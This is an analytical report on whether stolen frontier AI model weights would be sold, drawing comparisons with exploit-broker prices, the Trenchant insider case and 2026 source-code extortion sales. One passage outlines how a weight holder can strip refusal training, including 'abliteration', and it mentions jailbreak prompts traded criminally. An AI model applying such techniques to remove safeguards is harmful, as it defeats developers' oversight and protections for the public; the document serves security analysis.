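# Would stolen frontier AI model weights be sold in criminal markets?

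## What would be for sale, and what is on record so far

An artificial intelligence model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude is stored as a set of very large files. These files contain the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model works well. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts the number of weights in the billions. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep these files on servers they control and sell access to the model. A customer sends in text, and the company's computers run the model (engineers call this inference) and return an answer. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight. A thief who copied the weights of a closed model could run it without going through its developer, given enough hardware.

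Most writing on the theft of AI model weights is about preventing it. Less has been written about what a thief would do with the weights, which could include selling them. Criminals already trade software exploits, source code, company data, access to corporate networks and stolen AI accounts. Nobody has confirmed a sale of stolen weights from a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. Any judgement about such a trade therefore relies on comparisons with those other goods and on arithmetic.

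### The files, and what does not come with them

The size of the files is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Two bytes per parameter is common, and compression can reduce that to one byte or half a byte. A model with a trillion parameters, for example, takes up two terabytes at two bytes each and 500 gigabytes at half a byte. Developers of the leading closed models mostly keep their parameter counts secret. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of this theft, published by the research organisation RAND, estimates that frontier models are terabytes in size and predicts that they will grow.

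Two terabytes fit on a portable disk and take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so delivery to a buyer is only a minor inconvenience. Size matters more during the theft, because security staff are more likely to notice a transfer of terabytes than one of a few kilobytes. RAND counts this as an advantage for defenders.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the product of its training without paying for it. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A buyer wouldn't necessarily pay anything close to those amounts, because he pays for what the copy lets him do, and having only the weights limits that.

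According to RAND, someone holding stolen weights needs only two more things to abuse the model: computing power for inference and the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is easier to get, because it is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a skilled person might work it out from the shape of the weight files. The holder also needs serving software, which loads the weights onto many processors and answers requests. Free serving software exists for published designs, but somebody would have to adapt it to an unpublished one. Much of the product customers know is also separate from the model: the standing instructions, the search function, and the tools for running code and handling long tasks. A competent buyer could build substitutes, but they would take time to build and would not work as well.

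Training data and training methods are harder to replace. Without them, the holder can modify the stolen model but cannot make its successor. RAND (2026) later extended its framework to algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods behind a model, treating them as a separate asset that needs protection and could be stolen. A stolen model is frozen at the date of the theft while its developer and the developer's rivals continue to improve theirs, so a seller would have reason to sell quickly.

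Weights also differ from most stolen goods in that the thief takes a copy. The original stays in place and keeps working, so the developer may not notice the theft for some time. The thief still has the weights after selling them and can sell them again, as can each buyer.

The second is that the developer's safeguards do not constrain whoever holds the file. Some of them, such as filters on incoming and outgoing text and staff who watch for suspicious accounts, are part of the company's service and are not in the file. Others are in the weights, because the model was trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a holder can undo that training with examples of the model complying. A holder can also use a technique called abliteration, which involves comparing the model's internal activity when it refuses with its activity when it complies, isolating the pattern that goes with refusal, and editing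 the weights to suppress it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone." He was talking about published weights, but the same is true of stolen ones.

The main attraction for a criminal buyer is probably that the developer can't cut off someone who runs their own copy of the model. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development, it banned their accounts, which it could do because the model ran on a system it oversaw.

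### Where stolen digital goods change hands

Criminal markets differ mostly in who can see an offer. Anyone who registers on an open forum can read the advertisements, including police, journalists and the security firms that monitor such forums. Closed forums admit members on a recommendation, a deposit or some proof of past crimes. Extortion groups run leak sites, where they name a victim and threaten to publish or auction its data. They seek payment from the victim first, and often publish the data if nobody pays.

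Access brokers break into company networks and sell the access to other criminals. Exploit brokers buy working attack code and resell it, mostly to governments. A thief who already knows a buyer can contact them directly, without a broker, which leaves no advertisement for anyone to find.

Stolen weights suit a broker or private deal better than an open advertisement, because they are bulky, conspicuous and usable by few buyers. However, many thieves lack the contacts needed for such a sale. An open advertisement for a frontier model would reach many readers, but few could run the model, and the advertisement would probably alert the developer the same day. It could still serve as a threat if the thief's real aim was a ransom.

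### Who could take the weights, and who would want to sell

Nevo and colleagues sort attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it, and the labels are only examples of who might belong at each level.

| Level | Label | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
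| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or access from within |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A thousand people, years, up to $1 billion |

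The study pairs these with five security levels. A company at level 3 should be able to hold off attackers up to OC3. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* relays from the same story that level 3 may be enough to stop criminals but not state hackers. If the report is right, the leading companies' security is at about the level where an organised criminal group or a determined employee has some chance of stealing the weights and a capable state has a good chance.

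Criminal groups have the clearest motive to sell. They steal for money, they know the markets, and few of them own the hardware to run a frontier model. Their difficulty is getting in. RAND counted 38 ways to attack, of which only eight were probably beyond the three lowest levels of attacker but feasible for the top two. These figures do not measure the odds that a criminal gang could steal the complete weights from a frontier laboratory, because the experts who scored the attacks assumed an average technology company with ordinary protection and counted an attack as a success if it brought the thief nearer to the weights.

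Insiders start with part of that problem solved. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much else, but they generally agreed that insiders were a serious source of risk. An employee who copied the weights could do little with them at home, so the remaining options are to sell them, give them away or hand them to someone who had asked for them. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job, and in each of these the recipient is involved before the theft. What looks like an employee selling weights may therefore be a foreign service or a rival company commissioning the theft, without a criminal market. An insider acting alone would have to find a buyer, and would be easier to identify because few colleagues had the same access. Some insiders would not want money, and one who had a grievance or believed the model should be public would be more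 likely to release the weights for free.

States are the most capable of stealing model weights but probably the least willing to sell them. A government that steals a frontier model for its intelligence service or its own AI companies loses part of its advantage with every copy it sells, and a sale might expose the operation. Running the model as a paid public service also looks unattractive. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to undercut OpenAI on price. He makes an exception for a model that its developer had never released and that was better value than any other. He describes the piece as a quick sketch, but the reasoning holds up. North Korea might be more willing to sell weights, since its hackers steal cryptocurrency to fund the regime. Individual state hackers who moonlight might be, too.

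The thieves most able to steal weights are therefore the least willing to sell them. The people who set priorities for AI security worry most about thieves who would keep the weights. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked a national strategy to deter state theft and sabotage as the top priority. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for a firm that sells security services to AI companies, though such a firm would not obviously profit from a government deterrence strategy.

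### Thefts and leaks so far

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review backed by many governments, says that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. This is sensibly read as a statement about frontier models, since it is too strong if it covers all models. In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures, and the weights of its image model were soon circulating freely. Hobbyists blended them into so many other models that their origin became hard to trace. NovelAI had built the model by further training Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights were already public, so it was far from the frontier of general-purpose AI.

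In two better-known cases, language models leaked without a break-in. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared online. The chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model. RAND counts these as at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

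In all three cases the weights spread for free, and no sale has come to light. This is only weak evidence that stolen frontier weights wouldn't be sold. Meta had approved so many applicants that a copy of LLaMA had almost no scarcity value, and Mistral says it had already shared the miqu model fairly liberally, so neither leaker gave up much money by not selling. The NovelAI theft is stronger evidence, though it is a single, small case. The thief had an exclusive model that people were paying to use, and it still ended up as a free download.

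Since then, concern about theft has grown more than the number of known thefts. At the start of October 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to access their weights illegally. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report on his letters, Alper noted that few cases of stolen weights are known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many instances of distillation. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers, which produces an imitation without copying the original weights. Headlines about Chinese companies "stealing" American models usually concern distillation and are not evidence of a trade in weights.

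The thin record proves little about states, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. It is somewhat better evidence about open criminal markets, where sellers have to advertise and people are watching. For private sales, the strength of the evidence is somewhere in between.

One paper, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, claims that markets on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, already trade in stolen frontier weights. Good evidence would be a listing with a model name, a price, and, most importantly, a sample that somebody had tested against the real model. No confirmed sale of stolen frontier weights is on the public record, and companies that study criminal markets describe other goods. ReliaQuest, a security firm, found a broad market in access to AI: jailbreak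 prompts (wording that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse), discounted accounts, subscriptions to "dark" chatbots, lists of uncensored models, and specialists who build deepfake software to order. It did not list stolen weights. Rapid7, another security firm, describes much the same goods and adds deployments of open-weight models. Both companies sell protection against these threats, so they have no commercial reason to leave out the most alarming item.

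Sales of stolen frontier model weights could easily be reported by mistake. According to Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, the chatbots sold to criminals are repurposed open-weight models or wrappers around commercial services. Claremont Graduate University's *The AI Data Broker Economy* (2025) describes many of them as jailbreak prompts passed on to OpenAI's service. If a vendor falsely advertised such a product as a stolen frontier model, anyone counting advertisements could take it as evidence of a real sale. Predictions can also be mistaken for evidence. *The inevitable emergence of black market LLM infrastructure*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts an underground market in altered open-weight models, but anyone may download those models, so the prediction has no bearing on whether a stolen one has been sold. Unless a tested sample turns up,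 the Cloud Security Alliance's claim deserves little confidence, though nobody can rule it out, because a careful private sale would leave no evidence.

### Three conditions for a sale

A sale depends on three conditions, each of which can fail independently. The thief must want to sell the weights rather than keep them, give them away or demand a ransom from the developer. A buyer must be willing to pay enough to make the risk worthwhile, given the cost of hardware and what free models and stolen accounts can already do at the time. The two must also complete the deal, even though neither can go to court, the buyer cannot easily tell a frontier model from a relabelled free one, and the seller keeps a copy whatever he promises.

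The conditions also affect one another. A thief who expects a low price has less reason to sell, and a buyer who expects the seller to keep selling copies will offer less. Exploits are the natural place to start looking for prices, because they can also be copied and sold more than once, and people have paid large sums for them for years.

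## What stolen exploits sell for, and who buys them

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program, usually to break into someone's device. If the program's maker does not yet know about the flaw, or has not fixed it, the exploit is a zero-day. Breaking into a modern phone generally takes several exploits: one to run the attacker's code inside the web browser, another to get that code out of the closed-off area where the browser runs, and more to take over the core of the operating system. Traders call the complete set a full chain.

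Independent researchers find software flaws, as do companies that hire people to look for them. Whoever finds a flaw can report it to the software's maker for a reward, known as a bug bounty, or sell an exploit for it to a broker. Brokers advertise much higher prices. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Google's record bounty is $605,000, for a chain of five Android flaws in 2022, while one broker currently offers up to $5 million for an Android break-in. Brokers can offer so much because they don't tell the maker about the flaw, so it stays unfixed and the buyer can use the exploit.

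Governments are the main customers. They buy exploits from brokers, or finished spyware from surveillance vendors, which build exploits into products that police and intelligence agencies can use. Suppliers often serve one political camp. Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, sells hacking tools only to the US government and its allies. Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg, advertises that its end user is a country outside NATO.

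### The published prices

Brokers mostly kept their prices private until Zerodium published its own in 2015, according to Fortune (2016). The 2019 figures below come from Security Affairs and from CERT-EU (2019), a notice by the computer emergency team of the European Union's institutions. SecurityWeek reported Operation Zero's offer, and SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* gave the 2024 price list of Crowdfense, another broker. ForkLog reported the latest prices after the end of 2025.

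| When | Broker | iPhone, top offers | Android, top offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million | $5 million |
| After 2025 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |

These prices are the most a finder could receive. Crowdfense's offers in its 2024 programme started at $10,000, with proportionally less for incomplete exploit chains. It offered $3 million to $5 million for an iMessage or WhatsApp exploit, and at most a little over $3 million for a browser exploit. Operation Zero raised its offer from $200,000 to $20 million in a single announcement. That hundredfold increase looks at least partly like publicity, and no payment of that size is publicly known.

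Buyers pay the high prices for exclusive access to an exploit. Exodus Intelligence, a broker whose price list Fortune examined, offered a possible quarterly bonus to finders who kept quiet. Once a program's maker learns of a flaw, it can fix it, and the exploit stops working on every device that installs the fix. Each additional customer who uses an exploit makes it more likely that a victim or a security firm will notice, so a finder who sells the same exploit twice shortens its life for both buyers.

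### What Peter Williams got for eight stolen tools

Price lists are meant, at least in theory, for people who found their exploits honestly. The clearest evidence of what a thief is paid comes from the case of Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for his country's electronic intelligence agency before joining one of the firms that became Trenchant. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reconstructs his deals from court records.

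In April 2022 Williams opened an email account under the name John Taylor, contacted the broker Operation Zero over an encrypted channel and agreed to sell it one exploit for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. Over the next three years he sold the broker at least eight components. He copied the code to a portable drive from Trenchant's network in Washington and Sydney, which had no internet connection. He then moved it to his own computer, removed anything that pointed to him or his employer, and sent it on. It is unclear whether the broker knew who "John Taylor" was.

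Each tool had its own written contract. Operation Zero generally paid a lump sum once it had confirmed that the code worked, and owed more if the code kept working. In one deal, Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. A contract from December 2023 was for $2 million. His last, in June 2025, was for $500,000, split into an initial $300,000 and two later payments of $100,000 each. If there were exactly eight contracts totaling about $4 million, the five whose prices are not public averaged roughly $250,000 each.

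The court papers describe the $2 million as consistent with a bounty the broker had advertised that September, the same month it announced its $20 million offer. Williams's contract was for a tenth of that offer, perhaps because he was selling a single component, or a tool for a less valuable target than a phone. The public records do not describe the tools, so they do not show how much less a thief gets than an honest finder would for the same exploit.

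*Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, puts his receipts at $1.3 million, about a third of the up to $4 million the contracts were worth. Part of the gap arose because he was paid in instalments and had confessed by the time the last payment on the June contract was due, in September 2025. Zero Day is more cautious about the total, because the papers it read give $1.3 million as the minimum he received in upfront payments and do not specify whether he received more.

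The $35 million figure in most accounts of the case is an estimate of Trenchant's loss, possibly on only some of the tools, and the broker, Operation Zero, never paid anything close to it. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, a federal prosecutor gives it as the loss to the company, while an FBI official speaks of "$35 million of cyber trade secrets", as though it were the value of the goods. According to Zero Day, Williams told the FBI that at least two of the tools he sold amounted to a loss of about $35 million for Trenchant. It is not clear how he arrived at that, and his lawyer complained of having too little time to question the company's account of the harm. Trenchant could presumably have gone on selling those tools to several governments, while Operation Zero was buying from a stranger who could not guarantee that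 the code would keep working.

Trenchant learned in October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, that a foreign broker was selling a component of one of its products. Williams became general manager the same month, and the company put him in charge of the internal inquiry. He already had reason to think the tools were spreading, because he had noticed a South Korean broker using code he had written and sold to the Russians. He sold at least one more tool after that. He knew the FBI was investigating when he signed the June 2025 contract, and he met its agents soon afterwards. They confronted him with their evidence in August.

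On 24 February 2026 a federal judge in Washington sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. She also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewellery, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The court scheduled a further hearing in May on restitution for the $35 million, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Williams blamed burnout, depression and money troubles in a letter to the judge. An AI company would find it hard to screen out an insider like him, who was senior, trusted and formerly cleared by an intelligence service, but apparently willing to accept a few hundred thousand dollars for most of what he took.

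The case probably overstates how badly such thefts end for the thief, since it is public only because the FBI caught him. An insider who made a single sale to a buyer who never resold might have gone unnoticed.

### Where the broker sent the tools

On the day Williams was sentenced, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale* (2026), is the main official source on what happened to the tools after Williams sent them. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Treasury alleges that Operation Zero resold the stolen exploits to at least one unauthorised user. The public accounts do not name that user or give a price.

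The Treasury also alleges, according to SecurityWeek, that customers outside NATO carried out ransomware attacks with exploits bought from Operation Zero, and that Zelenyuk tried to sell to foreign intelligence agencies. One of the sanctioned associates, Oleg Kucherov, is a suspected member of Trickbot, a gang behind ransomware attacks on American hospitals. Nobody has tested these claims at trial, and they do not establish that a ransomware gang received any of the eight Trenchant tools. But they make it hard to assume that a broker with state customers keeps its exploits from criminals.

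On the same day, the State Department used for the first time a law that allows sanctions on anyone who knowingly takes part in, or benefits from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. Stealing the weights of an American frontier model would probably qualify, so a broker who handled them could expect similar sanctions. These might not do much to deter a company in St Petersburg, because they freeze property within US jurisdiction and bar Americans from dealing with the firm, and its business was with non-Americans.

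### Coruna: one kit, three groups

Williams's case gives prices but very little about the final users. More is known about who used Coruna, a set of iPhone exploits, than about what it sold for. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits, arranged in five full chains, that worked on iPhones running any version of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023.

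Google's analysts first captured part of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance vendor was using it against carefully chosen targets. That summer they found the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of local shops and industrial suppliers. It attacked only selected iPhone users in one area, and the analysts attribute the campaign to a suspected Russian espionage group. By the end of the year the kit was on a very large set of fake Chinese finance sites, where it attacked iPhone visitors regardless of location. The group behind those sites operated from China and wanted money. Its software searched infected phones for cryptocurrency wallets and for phrases such as "bank account". CyberScoop reported that the phone security firm iVerify counted at least 42,000 affected devices.

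Apple had fixed the newest of the kit's browser flaws in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit, so all three groups were attacking people who had not installed the fix. That seriously limits a spy who needs to reach one particular official, but it matters less to a thief who will rob anyone, because there are always enough phones that haven't been updated. This is probably why the kit was still worth having after it had lost much of its use for espionage.

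Google's list of the exploits also shows roughly how quickly they stop working. Five of the 23 gain initial entry through the browser. Each of the last four first works on the iOS version in which Apple fixed the one before. Apple fixed all five between December 2021 and January 2024, so whoever maintained the kit needed a new browser exploit about every six months.

Google says it is unclear how Coruna passed from one group to the next. It infers "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits" but gives no prices. A sale is the obvious explanation, but someone could also have captured and copied the kit, because an exploit has to reach the victim's phone to work. Google's own analysts collected the complete kit from the scam sites. An employee of any earlier holder could also have passed it on.

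According to The Hacker News (2026), TechCrunch reported that Trenchant had probably designed the Coruna kit, citing two former L3Harris employees. TechCrunch thought Operation Zero might have acquired the kit and resold it. The security researcher Costin Raiu pointed out that many of the exploits are named after birds, such as cassowary and terrorbird, as Trenchant's tools are. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) goes further and lists the kit as American-built, later leaked or stolen, and resold.

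Evidence that Coruna shares a technical origin with Operation Triangulation has grown stronger. Triangulation was a campaign against iPhones in Russia that the Russian government blamed on the US National Security Agency, and two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that also featured in it. The Russian security firm Kaspersky at first saw no sign of shared code and noted that working examples for both flaws were public. After comparing the code, Kaspersky (2026) concluded that the same author had written the exploits for the core of the operating system in both. This is evidence about who made Coruna, but not about how it got out. The Justice Department's statements about Williams do not mention the kit. The two cases may still be connected, with a Trenchant executive selling the kit to a Russian broker, the broker selling it to Russian spies, and Chinese thieves eventually obtaining it. Only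 reporting and inference support that account, however, and it needs an extra step to explain how a surveillance vendor's customer had the kit first.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a case similar to Coruna, in which several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups used a newer iPhone exploit chain from November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The users included the suspected Russian group from the Coruna case. They had different versions of the chain, and one group's copy contained an error that made it ignore an iOS release already two months old. Google's analysts took this as a hint that someone else had written that part months earlier. Apparently a buyer can use an exploit chain without being able to maintain it properly.

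### How far this carries over to model weights

An AI company employee with a copy of the weights could do much of what Williams did, starting by emailing a broker who already sells to governments, under a false name. States want both exploits and model weights, and a thief can copy either, but someone selling weights would have no established price to refer to. Brokers' published price lists cover ways into phones, browsers and messaging apps, and no broker is known to have named a price for a model. Williams's contracts are a poor guide to what weights would sell for, because they cover goods that a broker already knew how to sell. However, they suggest that what a thief is paid has little to do with how much the owner thinks the stolen goods are worth.

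Apple can repair the flaw behind a zero-day exploit, so the holder has to ration its use. No repair will stop stolen weights from running, and they lose value only as better models appear, however much the holder uses them. He can run them all day, and his main reason for discretion is to keep the developer or the police from finding him.

This weakens the arrangement that kept Williams's buyer reasonably safe from resale. Operation Zero owed him further payments only while the exploit worked. Selling it to other customers would have made a fix more likely and put his remaining payments at risk. Such a contract would do little to restrain someone selling weights, because the buyer's copy works just as well after the seller has sold others. The buyer could make later payments depend on the model not turning up anywhere else, but a quiet sale to a second government would be very hard to detect.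 A careful buyer would therefore pay little extra for a promise of exclusivity. Some buyers, such as fraud gangs, would not need exclusivity because they lose nothing when a foreign intelligence service runs the same model.

Sellers of stolen weights would find it harder to offer follow-on support. Williams could offer to keep an exploit working because he had the skill and still had access to Trenchant's code. Someone who has copied a model and left the company can offer only help in getting it running. An employee who stays could offer each new model as the company trains it, and a state might value this more than any single model. But each new model would require another conspicuous transfer past the security staff.

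Old exploits can also find buyers because they still work on devices that have not been updated. Coruna still worked in December 2025 because its victims had not updated their phones. This does not apply to stolen weights, which are worth almost nothing to a buyer once a free model does what he needs equally well, however good the stolen model was when the thief took it.

The need for hardware narrows the market further. An exploit can run from a laptop, and Coruna, a kit designed for espionage, reached its victims through ordinary web pages, so a gang of thieves could use it with equipment it already had. If the same gang had the weights of a frontier model, it would probably have to find someone else with the hardware to run them.

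## What stolen source code and company data fetch

No broker is known to publish prices for stolen source code as Crowdfense does for exploits, so the evidence comes from individual advertisements. These show asking prices, but outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone paid that much, or anything at all.

Three offers from 2026 were for material stolen from companies in or close to the AI industry: Mistral, the French model developer; GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's software; and Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI companies. Security researchers link all three thefts to TeamPCP, a group that hides malicious code in free tools programmers install, collects passwords and access keys from their machines, and uses them to get further into victims' systems. An extortion group called Lapsus$ offered the Mercor data and joined the GitHub sale. Because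 so few sellers were involved, the three prices are not independent evidence of market prices.

| Victim | What the sellers claimed to hold | Asking price | Terms | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, May | About 450 repositories, 5 GB | $25,000, negotiable | One buyer, or free release after a week | No confirmed sale; possibly released |
| GitHub, May to June | About 4,000 repositories | At least $50,000, then $95,000 | One buyer, or free release | Still on offer on 13 June; unclear since |
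| Mercor, March to July | 4 TB of code, personal data and video | $1 million, later $150,000 | Non-exclusive at first, later one buyer | Sellers claim sales; no buyer identified |

### Mistral

TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TeamPCP asked $25,000 for about 450 repositories, which are project folders that hold code and the history of its changes. TeamPCP was willing to negotiate and promised to sell to only one buyer, and it invited Mistral to be that buyer. It threatened to give the files away on criminal forums if nobody paid within a week.

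According to TeamPCP, the files contained code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. They could not have included the weights of a large model, because five gigabytes can hold only about ten billion parameters, even at half a byte each.

Mistral described a smaller incident. In a security notice, Mistral (2026) traced it to a developer's device and reported no impact on its infrastructure. The notice covers contaminated versions of the software that customers use to connect to Mistral's models, and does not mention stolen repositories. Those versions were online for about three hours. In a separate statement reported by TechRadar, the company acknowledged that the attackers had compromised a code management system, but said that the affected data was not part of its core repositories and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were untouched. If so,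 TeamPCP was selling secondary material, which would partly explain the price.

Nobody has confirmed a purchase. The *May 2026 Dark Web Breach Incident Trend Report* (2026), by the South Korean security firm AhnLab, refers to TeamPCP's "leak of AI company source code". The phrase could mean that the group carried out its threat, or only that it stole the code.

### GitHub

TeamPCP advertised GitHub's internal code for sale on 19 May. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Confirms Breach of Internal Repositories Via Malicious VS Code Extension*, the group said it would accept the best offer of at least $50,000, then delete its own copy. If nobody bought the code, it would release everything for free. GitHub confirmed that the thieves took about 3,800 repositories after an employee installed a malicious code editor extension.

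The price then rose to $95,000, and accounts differ on why. Black & White Path's *GitHub Breach Aftermath* describes TeamPCP selling the data to Lapsus$ for that amount. The Hacker News describes a joint sale by the two groups. CPO Magazine's *GitHub Hacker Claims Security Breach Involved About 4,000 Internal Repositories* also describes a joint sale, and reports that the price went up when TeamPCP moved the offer from BreachForums, a criminal forum, to the Lapsus$ site. The consultancy KPMG (2026) also describes Lapsus$ as "collaborating on extortion and monetization".

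The evidence supports a joint sale much better than a purchase by Lapsus$. The two groups were asking other people for $95,000. If Lapsus$ had just paid that much for the files, it would hardly have offered them at the same price and threatened to give them away. How the groups meant to split the money is not public.

On 13 June Lapsus$ listed the data on its leak site with the warning "If no buyer is found, we leak for free" (reproduced in Security Arsenal's *GITHUB INTERNAL*, 2026). Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included* attributes the 25 days between GitHub's disclosure and the listing to the time the group needed to sort and value the repositories. But KPMG's report of 2 June already gave the $95,000 price, so a simpler explanation is that nobody had paid it.

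It is unclear what happened to the data afterwards. SOCRadar's *GITHUB INTERNAL* (2026), an entry in a database of extortion victims, marks it as leaked, but no other account confirms that the files were released. The label may reflect a real release, since SOCRadar gave it to only three of Lapsus$'s 24 victims, but it could also have been applied automatically.

### Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce material that improves AI models, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the company had confirmed a breach through LiteLLM, a free tool for connecting software to AI services. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, breaks the claim down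 into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents.

Lapsus$ put the Mercor data up for auction, SecurityWeek reported. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the alleged price for the whole collection was $1 million, for a copy that the group could also sell to others. Mercor pays its contractors more than that every day, over $1.5 million. Kannegieter cautions that it's unclear how much of the collection was training data, which a rival AI company would want, and how much was information about the contractors.

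*Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous technical study, claims that Mercor paid a ransom to have its data removed from the leak site, and that Lapsus$ continued to offer the full set to private bidders. The ransom claim comes from Lapsus$ itself.

In July Lapsus$ replaced its listings with a farewell message. According to Lenta.ru's *Группировка Lapsus$* (2026), a Russian news report, the group wrote that it had already sold all the Mercor data to Chinese companies and would sell it once more, to a single buyer, for $150,000. It named no companies, and it had an obvious interest in looking successful. The identity of the sellers is also doubtful. The original Lapsus$ is believed to have stopped work in late 2022 after arrests. Help Net Security's *Brief hijack makes Elsevier domains redirect to LAPSUS$ “Chapter II” page* (2026), which covers a page that appeared in September, quotes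 researchers who found no evidence that the same people are behind the name today.

If both prices are genuine, the asking price fell 85 per cent in under four months, even though the later offer was supposedly exclusive. The first price may have been unrealistic, or the data may have lost value as copies spread. A buyer in July would have paid for exclusive use of data that, by the seller's account, several companies already had.

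The harm to Mercor is better documented than the thieves' income. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with the company and that the breach, now the subject of a class action, affected more than 40,000 people. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote of "Billions and billions of value" going to China. Yet *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion. As with Trenchant's tools, outsiders' estimates of the stolen goods' value have no apparent relation to the seller's asking price.

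### Why the owner is usually the best customer

Most stolen company data is worth more to the company than to anyone else. If the files come out, the company faces lawsuits, angry clients and perhaps a fine, while a stranger may find little in them to use. Extortion groups therefore demand payment from the victim first. If the victim refuses, some groups invite competitors and other interested parties to bid, sometimes for only part of the data, according to Rapid7's *From Extortion to E-commerce* (2025). The REvil gang pioneered these auctions in 2020.

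An auction also puts pressure on the victim, who faces a deadline and the risk that a rival will buy the files. TeamPCP insisted that its GitHub offer was "not a ransom", but a few days earlier it had invited Mistral to bid for Mistral's own code. Threatening to release the files for free is an odd way to sell to outsiders, because anyone who only wants to read the code can wait and get it for nothing. The threat works best on a buyer who needs to keep the files away from everyone else, mainly the owner. Carrying it out would also mean giving up any later sale, which may be why GitHub's files were still on offer in mid-June.

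Victims have become less willing to pay. Coveware, a company that helps victims deal with extortionists, found that 19 per cent of its clients paid in the third quarter of 2025 when attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything (TechRadar, *The end of ransomware?*). By the second quarter of 2026, the share had fallen to 15 per cent (Coveware, *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, 2026). Companies locked out of their own files have a stronger reason to pay, and Sophos (2026), a security firm, found that 48 per cent of victims with encrypted data did so.

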